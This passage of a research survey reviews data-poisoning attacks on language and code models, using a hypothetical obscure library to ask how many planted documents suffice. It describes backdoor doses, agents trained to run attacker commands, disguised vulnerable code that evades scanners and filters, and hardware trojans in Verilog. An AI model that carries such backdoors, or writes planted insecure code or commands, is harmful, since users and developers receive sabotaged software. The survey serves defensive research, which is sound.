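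The best defence under the conjecture works by voting. A developer splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and takes the majority answer, so one planted document can corrupt only one vote. Thinlib's 40 documents could be split into at most four parts of ten, and two corrupted parts could force a tie. Widelib's could be split into 4,000 such parts. Training thousands of language models is hardly practical, though, and a single ordinary model may tolerate far fewer planted documents than the conjecture allows. The team found that more efficient learning made the voting defence stronger. With better data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images, the defence tolerated about twice as many poisoned examples on one image dataset and over three times as many on another, at similar accuracy.

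The conjecture may exaggerate the danger in other respects. It assumes an attacker who knows the distribution of clean data and can remove examples as well as add them, while someone who publishes false web pages can usually only add them. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, object that these assumptions can make the conjecture too pessimistic about attacks that only add data to raise a model's overall error. They also note that *n* is usually unknown. In their tests on linear classifiers, planted data amounting to 3 percent of the clean set raised the error rate by less than 4 points on some pairs of handwritten digits and by over 30 points on a set of emails, so the number of planted examples alone does not predict the damage.

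### From classifiers to language models

All these theorems concern classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. A language model writes text one token at a time, and its training documents are not labelled by group. It may also learn a fact from one phrasing and fail to use it when a question is worded differently. Feldman expected deep networks to treat examples from the same group alike, but proved this only for simpler methods such as nearest-neighbour classifiers and, under certain conditions, linear ones.

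In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) studied how a language model's overall ability to predict clean text declines as the poisoning rate in its pretraining data rises. They proved that if the training objective changes smoothly with the rate, the damage generally grows with the square of the rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the damage. In their training runs, the damage followed a different power of the rate, which they explain by the influence of rare examples. The theory does not cover targeted attacks. Thinlib makes up so little of any general test set that a model could be wrong about it every time without visibly changing the average.

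The biggest obstacle to applying the impossibility result is that language models are not locally dependent, because they carry knowledge over from related languages and libraries. One rough way to allow for this is to treat such knowledge as *c* extra genuine documents, which changes the frequency-matching formula to

*k* / (*g* + *c* + *k*).

If related libraries support the true answer as much as 160 documents would, 20 planted documents give the false answer a probability of 9 percent on Thinlib, down from 33 percent. For an arbitrary default value, *c* might be close to zero. Other libraries can also support the false answer, for example when a planted parameter name follows a common convention and the real one does not.

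*Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) presents evidence that models can combine memorised rare examples with other things they have learned. This is useful when the examples are true, but it could also spread a false statement about one Thinlib function to programs that no planted document describes.

The formulas also leave out any minimum dose. A statement may have to appear a certain number of times in the training data before a model learns anything from it, which would be consistent with the near-constant doses in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). If the minimum for a false fact about Thinlib were 100 documents, the attacker would have to plant 100 even with a tolerance of four. Widelib would still be harder to poison, but by a much smaller factor than a thousand.

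## Training experiments: how many planted documents are enough

Before 2025, experiments on poisoned pretraining usually fixed the poisoning rate. Zhang and colleagues found that their gibberish backdoor survived later training when only 0.001 percent of the pretraining tokens were poisoned. All their models trained on the same number of tokens, so that rate always came to one million planted tokens, and the results could not show whether the attack depended on the share of poisoned tokens or the number.

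### The same 250 documents in models of every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, which tests the two possibilities by keeping the number of planted documents fixed while the training set grows. The team came from the UK AI Security Institute, the AI company Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities. They pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, which earlier research had found to be the most efficient use of computing power. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount, so the training sets ranged from 6 to 260 billion tokens. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 planted documents into each set at random positions and trained three models for each combination, 72 in total.

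The planted documents trained the model to switch from ordinary text to gibberish after a trigger. The team measured this by perplexity, a score that rises as text becomes less predictable. They had each model continue 300 test passages with and without the trigger, and counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

The attack worked at every model size with 250 documents but at none with 100. The table shows the runs with 250 documents and 20 tokens per parameter. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from the charts in Anthropic's summary of the experiments.

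| Parameters | Training tokens | Planted share of tokens | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 240 |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 410 to 520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 400 to 500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 400 to 500 |

The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, yet it was no harder to poison. With 500 documents, all four models ended at similar levels, between about 355 and 460.

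The larger models in these runs also trained on more clean text, so two effects could have cancelled out. The extra text might weaken the attack while a larger model learns more from each planted document. The runs on half and double the data help separate these effects. In the 600-million-parameter model, the gibberish set in after roughly 150 to 250 planted documents whether the training set held 6, 12 or 24 billion tokens, so diluting the poison fourfold made little difference. In the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models it set in after only about 100 to 125, which suggests that larger models do learn faster. The attack failed with 100 planted documents because those runs ended just short of the point where it starts to work.

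Producing gibberish is easy for a model to learn. Anthropic calls the behaviours in these tests low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex attacks such as backdoors in code. Getting 250 documents into a training set is a separate problem. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) estimates that about 0.13 percent of attempts to plant a comment on a web page would end up in the data. At that rate, planting 250 documents would take roughly 190,000 attempts.

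### Other backdoors, and how they fade

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed pretraining Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy its developers had saved and published from the halfway point, and varied the poisoning rate from 0.1 to 5 percent. Models trained on the same number of planted examples had similar attack success rates, regardless of the poisoning rate.

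A model updates its weights once per batch, a group of examples that it processes together. The attack took more planted examples when each batch contained many of them. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour. When they trained on batches made up entirely of planted examples, the attack needed four batches, or about 4,000 examples, to reach a high success rate. It needed about four batches whether the model had completed a quarter, half or nearly all of its pretraining.

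Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The team taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, and the number of planted examples mattered far more than whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 clean ones. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service, the switch to German took between 50 and 90 planted examples to succeed more than 80 percent of the time, in datasets of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. They summarised the GPT-3.5 results with a fitted formula,

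attack success rate ≈ (2 / *N*)^(0.9^*k*),

where *N* is the size of the dataset and *k* is the dose. To keep the success rate constant as the dataset grows, 0.9^*k* × ln(*N*/2) has to stay the same. The dose therefore grows only with the logarithm of the logarithm of *N*, and going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples adds about five planted ones. The formula is a rough description, and the team warns that many others would fit the same range of data. The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, had a larger effect. Raising it sixteenfold cut the dose from 90 examples to 20.

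Further training on clean data weakened the backdoors. In Pythia, the backdoor's success rate fell slowly over at least 1,700 more updates. The speed depended on how the team had mixed in the planted examples, but they found no clear rule. In Llama, the rate fell to almost zero when 100,000 clean examples followed all the planted ones. Training aimed at the planted behaviour worked much faster. After 100 examples of German questions with English answers, the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 dropped below 30 percent, and similar training brought it close to zero in Pythia.

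A developer who does not know what an attacker has planted cannot write such examples. Later training may also contain nothing about an obscure library. A false rule about that library would then fade only through general forgetting, along with any true facts the model had learned about it.

### A harmful action planted in pretraining

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a behaviour with more serious consequences. They wanted a command-line agent, which operates a computer by typing commands, to run a command chosen by the attacker. They pretrained three models on 100 billion tokens of web text, 0.1 percent of it planted, and then turned them into agents using only clean data. This later training used example conversations, preferred answers, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

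The team tried two triggers. One occurs naturally in the user's request, as part of a file path typical of a particular organisation. The other is a rare string that an attacker would have to insert into something the agent reads. They gave each finished agent 32 tries at every test prompt and counted the attack as successful if the planted command appeared at least once. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the attack succeeded and the percentage of individual tries that produced the command, averaged over three training runs.

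| Parameters | Natural trigger, 32 tries | Natural trigger, single try | Rare string, 32 tries | Rare string, single try |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| 4 billion | 92.7 | 50.9 | 10.5 | 1.8 |

Larger models were easier to poison, although the dose and the rate were the same for all three sizes. But individual runs varied widely. The three 1.7-billion-parameter models produced the command 24 to 84 percent of the time with the natural trigger. Models trained without planted data never produced it, and poisoned models almost never did without the trigger.

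The gap between the two triggers results partly from the test design. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where the planted command was a plausible answer, while the rare string appeared in unrelated tasks where the command made no sense.

A poisoning rate of 0.1 percent came to about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that was enough to produce gibberish. Hu and colleagues also tested 250 documents in five setups, running each once. Two used the rare string, in the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter models, and three used the natural trigger, one at each model size. The attack success rate was zero in all five. With 2,500 documents and the rare string, the 4-billion-parameter model produced the command on 1.4 percent of prompts in 32 tries.

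In the runs with 50,000 planted documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.8 percent in the 4-billion-parameter model, which trained on 100 billion tokens, and 20.8 percent in the 1.7-billion-parameter model, which trained on 40 billion. The difference could mean that the proportion of planted documents matters, since the smaller training set diluted them less. But the models also differ in size, and a single run of each is weak evidence when repeated runs vary so much.

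### Why plain statements worked better than imitated dialogues

All the figures above come from planted documents that state the rule in ordinary prose, in the style of changelogs, manual pages or forum answers. Hu and colleagues also planted imitation transcripts, in which a user's message contains the trigger and the assistant replies with the command. The transcripts worked far worse than prose, even though they look like the conversations the agent will later have. In the 4-billion-parameter model, they succeeded on 3.2 percent of prompts with the natural trigger, compared with 92.7 percent for prose, and on none of the prompts with the rare string.

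The team's explanation is that transcripts teach a way of responding, which later training on clean conversations overwrites, while prose teaches something more like a fact about what a situation calls for. The clean conversations teach the model how to use its tools but don't contradict that fact, so the model still acts on it, even in a format that never appeared in the planted documents.

They did not test this explanation directly. The prose documents came in 50 styles and the transcripts in only 20, so the greater variety may account for some of the difference. If the explanation is right, false documentation is well suited to poisoning, because a manual page consists of plain statements about what to do.

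### False claims taught through user feedback

Experiments on false claims that need no trigger are closer to the case of an obscure library, and their results are more mixed.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies models that companies update using public feedback. The attacker is an ordinary user who cannot write training text but can get the model to produce a false statement and then rate it positively. In tests with invented financial news, adding 100 such ratings to 10,000 ordinary ones raised how often a 7-billion-parameter model chose the false statement in multiple-choice questions from 34 to 73 percent. The number of planted ratings again mattered more than their share. The team suggests that ratings on other subjects do not cancel the attack because they change the model in unrelated directions.

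Answers to open-ended questions were much harder to poison. When the model had to answer in its own words about the false news or an invented animal, it went back to its original answers even after training on 5,000 ratings, 2,000 of them planted. With 5,000 planted out of 10,000, it gave the false answer 16 percent of the time. The model was still hard to poison on the invented animal, which no genuine documents describe, so a lack of competing text does not by itself make a false claim easy to plant, at least through ratings.

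Insecure code was easier to induce. After 200 planted ratings out of 2,000, the model turned off the check on a server's security certificate in 60 percent of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues think this is because the model could already write both the secure and the insecure version, so training only had to change which one it was more likely to write. By the same reasoning, it may be easier to make a model recommend an existing but unsafe Thinlib setting than a function that does not exist.

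### Medical misinformation and other well-covered subjects

Medicine is nearly the opposite of a low-resource domain. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), published in *Nature Medicine*, describes experiments with The Pile, a public collection of training text that includes many medical papers. The team replaced some of this text with machine-written articles containing false medical claims. Replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation, in 2,000 articles, raised harmful content by 4.8 percent, according to a passage from the paper quoted in Futurism's *Poison the AI Well*.

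The planted articles competed with a large amount of genuine text. According to Kowatek's press account, *It’s remarkably easy to inject new medical misinformation into LLMs*, each of the 60 medical topics in the study appears in The Pile more than 200,000 times on average. The frequency varies widely by topic. A supplement to the *Nature Medicine* article shows that terms for depression and strokes are among the most frequent, while the names of specific medicines are among the rarest.

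The press account also reports that over 7 percent of answers were harmful at a poisoning rate of 0.001 percent, and over 10 percent at a rate of 0.01 percent. Some of these answers would have been harmful without any poisoning. The effect is modest and grows gradually, unlike the sudden onset of gibberish in the backdoor experiments. If false statements compete with true ones, the effect should be gradual, although the genuine text did not completely cancel the effect of the false articles.

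In a simpler test, reported in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) further trained eight models on statements that named the wrong capital for a country. After 500 false statements per country, two small models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases each. After 1,000, all eight models preferred the false capital at least 95.8 percent of the time. Knowledge from pretraining protected some facts against 500 false statements, but few, if any, against 1,000.

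The damage was much smaller when the models had to use the fact. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed program picks a country's capital from eight cities, using only the model's answers to yes-or-no questions. The share of games that ended on the false capital was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points higher than for models trained on true statements. For some countries, games ended on the false capital more often than before even though the model still preferred the true one. A model's answer about Thinlib's default may therefore be a poor guide to the code it will write.

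For less familiar claims, extra documents may have less effect once a model has seen a few dozen or a hundred. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on 40 false facts. The model's measured rate of belief rose from 8 percent with one document per fact to 28 percent with 100, but only to 32 percent with 500. This test used no clean text, so it shows the effect of repetition without dilution.

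### Dose against rate

In most of these experiments, clean text on unrelated subjects offered little protection against a targeted attack. Some clean text can even help the attacker. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 5,000 lists of numbers that another copy of the model had written under an instruction to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but a model can pick up traits from such output if it started out identical to the model that wrote it. The user had the same name in every request for these lists.

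After training on these lists alone, the model never answered in German. The team then added 100,000 ordinary lists requested by other users, and the model answered in German to 72 percent of prompts that contained the name and to none of the others. They explain that the planted lists alone do not show whether the trait goes with the name or with the task, and that the clean lists rule out the task. Even with clean data, a minimum number of planted examples was still needed. In a similar experiment with old-fashioned bird names, one model answered the trigger name in a nineteenth-century manner 77 percent of the time after training on 600 planted examples among about 20,000 clean ones, but under 8 percent of the time with 100 planted examples in a dataset of the same size.

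The poisoning rate is still the right measure for the general loss of quality that Halder and colleagues studied, to which larger models were more sensitive. An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with the whole training set, but changing its answers about a single subject only requires competing with text on that subject.

This is also the main difficulty in interpreting the result about 250 documents. The trigger in those experiments had almost no genuine uses in the training data, so the number of genuine documents in the frequency-matching formula, *g*, was close to zero. The planted documents therefore made up nearly all the text containing the trigger, however many there were. Because adding clean text leaves *g* near zero, we would expect the required dose to be nearly constant, with a minimum set by how many examples the model needs to learn the behaviour.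 The experiments refute the idea that the rate matters for such attacks, but they cannot distinguish an effect of the absolute dose from an effect of the dose relative to genuine text on the subject.

The minimum number of planted documents depends on what the attacker wants. It was between 100 and 250 for making a model output gibberish, which the team tested immediately after pretraining. Making a model output a specific command even after three further stages of training took far more documents.

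For a popular subject, the rate and the relative dose are hard to tell apart, because a larger training set usually contains more genuine text on the subject too. The medical team estimated that an attack like theirs on a version of Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, which they got by multiplying 2,000 by the growth in the training set. That estimate is reasonable if the relative dose matters and the larger training set contains 20 times as much genuine text about vaccines, but 2,000 articles would still be enough if only the absolute dose mattered. The same scaling would not work for Thinlib, because once a developer has collected all 40 pages about it, a larger training set adds no more genuine text.

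### What carries over to a small library

An obscure library's name works much like the trigger in the backdoor experiments, because it is rare in the training data and appears in nearly every question about the library. Pages about other libraries might even serve the same purpose as the clean lists in Clarke's experiment, by showing the model that the false rule applies only to this library. But unlike the trigger in those experiments, the name also appears in Thinlib's 40 genuine pages, which give the right answer.

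Suppose a model learned nothing about a library from fewer than 250 documents. An attacker would then have to plant at least 250 documents about whichever library they targeted. Under frequency matching, 250 planted documents would give the false answer a probability of 86 percent for Thinlib and 0.6 percent for Widelib, so the minimum would be enough only against Thinlib.

However, there is no good reason to think that the minimum for a false fact is 250. It could be higher if the fact has to affect the code a model writes as well as its answers to direct questions. It could also be much lower. GPT-4o's scores on moderately common cloud functions suggest that a large model can learn many true details from a few dozen examples, and there is no obvious reason it would learn false ones more slowly.

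A small model would probably learn little from Thinlib's 40 genuine pages or from 40 false ones. A more capable model would learn from both, so advances that make models better at obscure libraries may also reduce the number of false pages an attacker has to write.

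## Training experiments on code models

Researchers who poison code models have mostly done so during fine-tuning, which takes far less compute than pretraining. They usually plant vulnerable code, which works but leaves an opening for an attacker. A model would learn this kind of vulnerability from a false page that presents an insecure Thinlib setting as the default, so these experiments are closer to the threat against an obscure library than the ones with gibberish or German answers.

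### From insecure suggestions to disguised ones

Schuster, Song and colleagues began this line of work in 2021 with *You Autocomplete Me*. They added insecure Python code to the training data of GPT-2 and another completion model, and the models then suggested a weak mode of encryption to programmers. They also tried a narrower attack that mainly affected the files of one project or developer. In *Poison with Style* (2026), Tran, Boshmaf and colleagues object that the broader attack was easy to notice because the bad suggestion appeared whenever a program called an encryption function. A model trained on false information about a library would likewise repeat the error whenever a program used that library.

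Static analysis tools, which scan code for known bad patterns without running it, can find such snippets in training data. *RTL-Breaker* (Mankali, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) describes the next attacks as a game of cat and mouse with these tools. In *TrojanPuzzle* (2023), Aghakhani, Dai and colleagues hid the insecure code in comments and docstrings, the explanatory text inside a program. They planted 160 files in a fine-tuning set of 80,000 Python files, a poisoning rate of 0.2 percent. When a prompt contained the trigger, the models sometimes wrote the insecure code as part of a working program. A code model can therefore learn code from explanatory text and use it, and an attack through a false manual page would rely on this.

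Cotroneo, Improta and colleagues poisoned models without using a trigger in *Vulnerabilities in AI Code Generators* (2023, published in 2024). Their training data paired English descriptions with short pieces of Python. In up to about 6 percent of the pairs, they replaced the safe code with a vulnerable equivalent and kept the description. The models then produced vulnerable code for ordinary requests. How often they did so depended strongly on the model and the poisoning rate, but not on the type of vulnerability. The pretrained models' code was otherwise as correct as before. Because each replacement added a vulnerable example and removed a safe one, the experiment could not separate the two effects.

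In *CodeBreaker* (2024), Yan, Wang and colleagues returned to trigger-based attacks on Python code completion. They used a language model to rewrite the vulnerable code so that scanners missed it in both the planted files and the poisoned model's output. Passing a scan therefore doesn't guarantee that training data is clean, although the researchers targeted particular scanners and could test against them first.

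### Twenty planted examples in a growing dataset

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) knew of no earlier study of code models at poisoning rates below 0.1 percent when they wrote *Which Factors Make Code LLMs More Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks?* They fine-tuned three small models, CodeT5, CodeT5+ and PLBART, to summarise Java functions in a sentence. Each planted example paired a function containing a trigger with a false, reassuring summary. Although the models did not generate code, a reviewer who trusts such summaries could approve a harmful change.

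The experiments used three types of trigger: a fixed line of code, a line that varied according to a template, and a line that a language model wrote to suit each function. With 10,000 functions in the training set, a single planted example had no effect, but nine produced an attack success rate above 80 percent in eight of the nine combinations of model and trigger type. The team then kept the number of planted examples at 20 and enlarged the dataset, first to between 100,000 and 300,000 functions and then to the full 454,451. The table gives the attack success rate in percent.

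| Model and trigger | 300,000 functions | 454,451 functions |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5, fixed line | 82.9 | 2.2 |
| CodeT5, template | 51.8 | 14.1 |
| CodeT5+, fixed line | 61.1 | 2.9 |
| CodeT5+, template | 10.3 | 0.2 |
| CodeT5+, model-written line | 49.4 | 0.02 |

The poisoning rate alone does not determine whether an attack succeeds. CodeT5 and CodeT5+ learned the backdoor from 20 planted examples in 200,000 but not from one in 10,000, although the rate was 0.01 percent in both cases.

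Adding about 150,000 clean functions to the 300,000 nearly eliminated the fixed-line attack, so its success does not depend on the dose alone either. PLBART learned this backdoor from nine examples in 10,000 but never from 20 in datasets of 100,000 or more. Wang and colleagues present the full-dataset result of 2 percent as a successful attack. That is more than a clean model would produce by chance, but far below 83 percent. Unrelated data protected these models more than it protected the ones that Souly and colleagues pretrained.

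Some of the variation is probably due to chance. The template trigger's success rate on CodeT5 was 10 percent at 250,000 functions and 52 percent at 300,000, and dilution cannot explain a rise. With so few planted examples, their order in training could matter a good deal.

The team also chose a default setting that favoured the attacker, updating the model after every example. At a poisoning rate of 0.1 percent, the average success rate was over 80 percent with this setting and under 5 percent with batches of 32. The team attributes the drop to a planted example sharing its update with clean examples in a larger batch, instead of having one to itself. But larger batches also mean fewer updates, about 3,000 instead of 100,000 over ten passes through 10,000 functions. PLBART barely learned to summarise with batches of 32, so part of the apparent protection came from training the model less.

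More passes through the data sometimes weakened the attack. With five planted examples and a fixed trigger, the attack on CodeT5+ succeeded over 90 percent of the time after the fourth pass, but only about 25 percent of the time by the tenth. The team suspects that the model had started to memorise the five functions as wholes instead of learning the trigger they shared. A model trained on a few near-identical false pages about Thinlib might likewise memorise those pages without learning a rule that it applies elsewhere.

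They also tested a common defence called spectral signatures, which discards the training examples whose internal representations stand out most from the rest. It removed none of the planted examples from a set with 8 in 10,000 or from one with 20 in 300,000. Earlier studies had reported over 90 percent precision when 1 percent of the data was poisoned. Following the usual procedure, the team let the filter discard one and a half times as many examples as they had planted, so it could remove only 12 from the first set and 30 from the second. A filter allowed to discard more might have caught some of the planted examples, but it would also have discarded more clean data.

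### When the attacker trains the model

Developers often download models that somebody else has fine-tuned. An attacker who does the fine-tuning controls the whole training process and does not need planted pages to get past a filter.

*Poison with Style* uses the formatting of a programmer's code as the trigger, so the prompt doesn't need to contain a special word. Tran and colleagues first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on more than 100,000 real Python scripts in five common styles, to teach it to tell them apart. They then trained it on machine-written examples in which one style led to vulnerable code and others led to secure code. They did this separately for five weaknesses, with roughly 14,000 to 33,000 examples each, half of them poisoned.

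The next table shows how often, in percent, the model wrote vulnerable code when the prompt had the trigger style. The second column covers real scripts the team selected because they involve the kind of task where the weakness arises, and the third covers 1,000 real scripts chosen at random.

| Weakness | Team's generated test set | Relevant real scripts | Random real scripts |
|---|---|---|---|
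| Missing input checks | 94.9 | 90.9 | 46.8 |
| Access to forbidden files | 87.6 | 64.8 | 29.8 |
| Injected system commands | 93.0 | 80.9 | 30.8 |
| Cross-site scripting | 94.1 | 95.2 | 83.2 |
| Injected database queries | 67.2 | 35.3 | 1.0 |

The headline figure of 95 percent is for missing input checks in the generated test set. Low rates on random scripts are partly to be expected, since a script that doesn't use a database gives the model little chance to write an unsafe query. On relevant real scripts without the trigger, the poisoned models wrote vulnerable code 1 to 10 percent of the time.

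According to the paper's abstract, models poisoned to omit input checks lost less than 5 percent on two ordinary coding benchmarks, but the detailed results show losses of 5.4 and 6.9 percentage points. Across all five weaknesses, losses ranged from 2.5 to 11.6 points. A developer who compared the downloaded model with the original might notice the larger losses, but not their cause.

Coding agents add another danger, because they run commands as well as write code. In November 2026, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warned in *Trained to betray*, a post on Microsoft's security blog, that poisoned datasets and published models can cause agents to run an attacker's commands. Three of them also worked on *Kerkoporta*, an experiment from Northeastern University and Microsoft. Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two Qwen3.5 models, with 4 and 9 billion parameters, on about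 2,400 records of a larger model solving coding tasks. They added poisoned records in which the agent reads a trigger in a file or other tool output and responds with a harmful command. Each poisoned record had a clean twin without the trigger.

They tested the agents on new tasks of the kind used in training and on five public repositories that were not in the training data. The table shows the results for the five repositories. The record counts and shares are approximate figures calculated from the size of the clean dataset.

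| Poisoned records per 100 clean ones | Poisoned records | Share of all training records | Success on unfamiliar repositories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 240 | 8% | 0% |
| 25 | 600 | 17% | 33 to 63% |
| 50 | 1,200 | 25% | 84 to 95% |

The ranges cover three harmful commands and both models, but the zero comes from tests with one command. On familiar kinds of task, success was already 86 to 100 percent with 600 poisoned records. A model can therefore learn a planted rule in one setting and fail to apply it in others. This may be why the attack took many more examples than teaching GPT-3.5 to switch to German, a behaviour that fits almost any question.

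The planted records also included written reasoning that connected the trigger with the command. Without it, success on unfamiliar repositories fell to 1 percent or less, even with 1,200 records. On familiar tasks, the smaller model also stopped running the command, but the larger one still ran it 61 percent of the time. Code files on the web rarely include such reasoning, which is a reason to doubt that planted code alone would easily produce this behaviour. Documentation does explain the reasons for doing something, however, and Hu and colleagues used a much larger dose of prose in pretraining to plant a harmful command.

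Later training on clean tasks did not remove the backdoor. After 12 steps of reinforcement learning, the 4-billion-parameter model scored 36 percent on a terminal benchmark, compared with 31 percent for the clean version, and the attack still worked 96 percent of the time. The larger model recovered less. After 22 steps, its score on a second benchmark of real software bugs stayed at 47 percent, compared with 54 percent for the clean version. The training was short, with 100 to 200 tasks, and longer training might have had more effect.

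### Owners who poison their own code

Some programmers do not want companies to train models on their code. In *Train in Vain*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way for these programmers to publish working code that makes models trained on it worse. Their tool, FunPoison, inserts short, harmless statements into functions. The program still compiles and gives the same results. A widely used Java library passed all 57,764 of its tests after the team altered 191 of its 1,908 functions.

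In tests of the poisoning method FunPoison, researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B on 100,000 Java functions. The model solved 31 percent of the benchmark tasks before this training and 38 percent after training on clean functions. When FunPoison had altered 10 percent of the functions, the model solved 20 percent, fewer than before training. The effect was smaller for CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, which solved 30 percent without fine-tuning, 38 percent after clean fine-tuning and 30 percent after poisoned fine-tuning.

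In a control experiment, the team put the same statements inside branches that the program never runs. With 10 percent of the functions altered this way, the model again solved 38 percent of the tasks. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the statements cause harm when they are placed where the program executes them. But a model does not run the code it is trained on. Another possible explanation is that the branches marked the odd statements, so the model learned to keep them separate from normal code.

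FunPoison makes a model worse at programming in general, which requires poisoning a large share of the training data, in this case ten percent, or 10,000 functions. Poisoning on that scale is no threat to a large pretraining run unless very many code owners take part. A small vendor could more easily alter most of the public code that uses its own product. That code would still contain correct calls to the product, so a model might learn the right functions along with some clutter, but nobody has tested this on just one library's code.

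### Verilog, the closest case to a low-resource domain

Software turns a circuit description written in Verilog into the physical layout of a chip. Companies treat these descriptions as trade secrets, so they publish few of them. Fewer people design chips than write software, and making a working chip from a freely shared design costs more than running a program. As a result, much of the best Verilog is in private collections. Mankali and colleagues note that the chip company NVIDIA trained a model called ChipNeMo partly on its own internal design files. Outsiders have to rely on public repositories and textbooks.

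Mistakes in hardware are also harder to undo. A software company can send out a corrected version, but the circuits of a finished chip are fixed. To correct a mistake, the manufacturer has to change the design, make new masks (the stencils used to print the circuits) and produce new chips, which can take months and cost millions of dollars. In 1994, Intel offered to replace Pentium processors that made errors in some division calculations, and it took a charge of $475 million. Software can sometimes avoid using the faulty part of a chip, and the owner of a programmable chip, called an FPGA, can reconfigure its circuits.

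In RTL-Breaker, Mankali and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on public Verilog that they had filtered for valid syntax. They poisoned 4 to 5 percent of the examples. For a memory module, they used four or five poisoned examples and 95 clean ones. They used GPT-3.5 to reword both kinds for variety. In five case studies, they placed the trigger in different parts of the prompt or code, such as a comment, a module name or a signal name.

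The poisoned model produced circuits that were wrong only in rare situations. One memory returned a false value at a single address, and a queue silently dropped one particular piece of data. In another case, the model wrote an adder that gave correct sums but used a slower design, so checking the sums would not reveal the change.

On VerilogEval, a standard benchmark, two of the poisoned models scored 97 and 95 percent of what the clean model scored. The benchmark's prompts don't contain the triggers, so these scores were very unlikely to reveal the attack. Removing all comments from the training data would get rid of triggers hidden there, but the clean model's score was 1.62 times as high with comments as without them. Developers in a field with little training text can't easily do without the explanations that comments provide.

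Mankali and colleagues say that the model produced the faults reliably, but they show only individual outputs and give no attack success rate over many prompts. Their results show that such an attack is possible in Verilog. The team did not run the same attack in Python, so it remains unknown whether the attack takes fewer examples in Verilog.

Chip designers also test much more thoroughly than most programmers. They compare a design with a reference model of how it should behave, which would catch many simple faults. RTL-Breaker acknowledges that an attacker would need errors that appear only under conditions the tests are unlikely to cover. If the engineers based their reference model on the same false documentation, the comparison could miss an error present in both, though RTL-Breaker did not examine this.

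### Did anyone vary the number of genuine examples?

None of the experiments on code models kept the dose fixed while changing the number of genuine examples on the same subject, which would have directly tested whether Thinlib is easier to poison than Widelib.

| Experiment | Language | Planted examples | Main things varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Java | 1 to 1,000 of 10,000, and 20 of up to 454,451 | Dose, dataset size, trigger, batch size |
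| Tran and colleagues | Python | About 7,000 to 16,000 | Weakness, model, style, stages of training |
| Syros and colleagues | Mixed coding tasks | Up to about 1,200 | Dose and rate together |
| Xiao and colleagues | Java | 1,000 to 100,000 | Dose and rate together |
| Mankali and colleagues | Verilog | 4 or 5 per 95 clean | Type of circuit, place of trigger |

RTL-Breaker is not a clear exception, although it mixed a handful of planted examples with 95 genuine ones for the same type of circuit. The genuine examples lacked the trigger, so for a prompt that contained it, the planted examples were nearly the only evidence, much as in the pretraining experiments with 250 documents. The team also kept the proportions about the same throughout.

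Wang and colleagues kept 20 planted examples in their dataset and enlarged it by adding general Java functions. This tests whether unrelated text dilutes the effect of the poisoning and, to some extent, whether functions that share ordinary words with the trigger do.

Their experiment on rare words is closer to the missing test. They trained 96 models, each with a different word in an otherwise identical trigger. The poisoning rate was 0.1 percent, or about ten planted examples in their usual set of 10,000. Each word appeared in 0.1 to 1 percent of the clean functions, or roughly 10 to 100 functions. The number of clean examples containing the word therefore varied tenfold while the number of planted examples stayed the same.

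Rarer words made the attack slightly more successful. The correlation between a word's frequency and the success rate was −0.22 for CodeT5, −0.11 for CodeT5+ and −0.40 for PLBART. The result for CodeT5+ was not statistically significant, perhaps because nearly every attack on it succeeded. Frequency therefore accounts for at most 16 percent of the variation in success rate (the square of −0.40). Of the 18 attacks that used six symbols absent from the clean data, 17 did better than average.

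This only weakly supports the idea that genuine examples protect a subject. The clean functions contained the word but not the rest of the trigger, so a model could distinguish them from the poisoned examples and learn both with little conflict. The words also differed in ways other than frequency. A genuine page about Thinlib's default contradicts a false page much more directly than a clean function contradicts a poisoned one, so it could have a larger effect.

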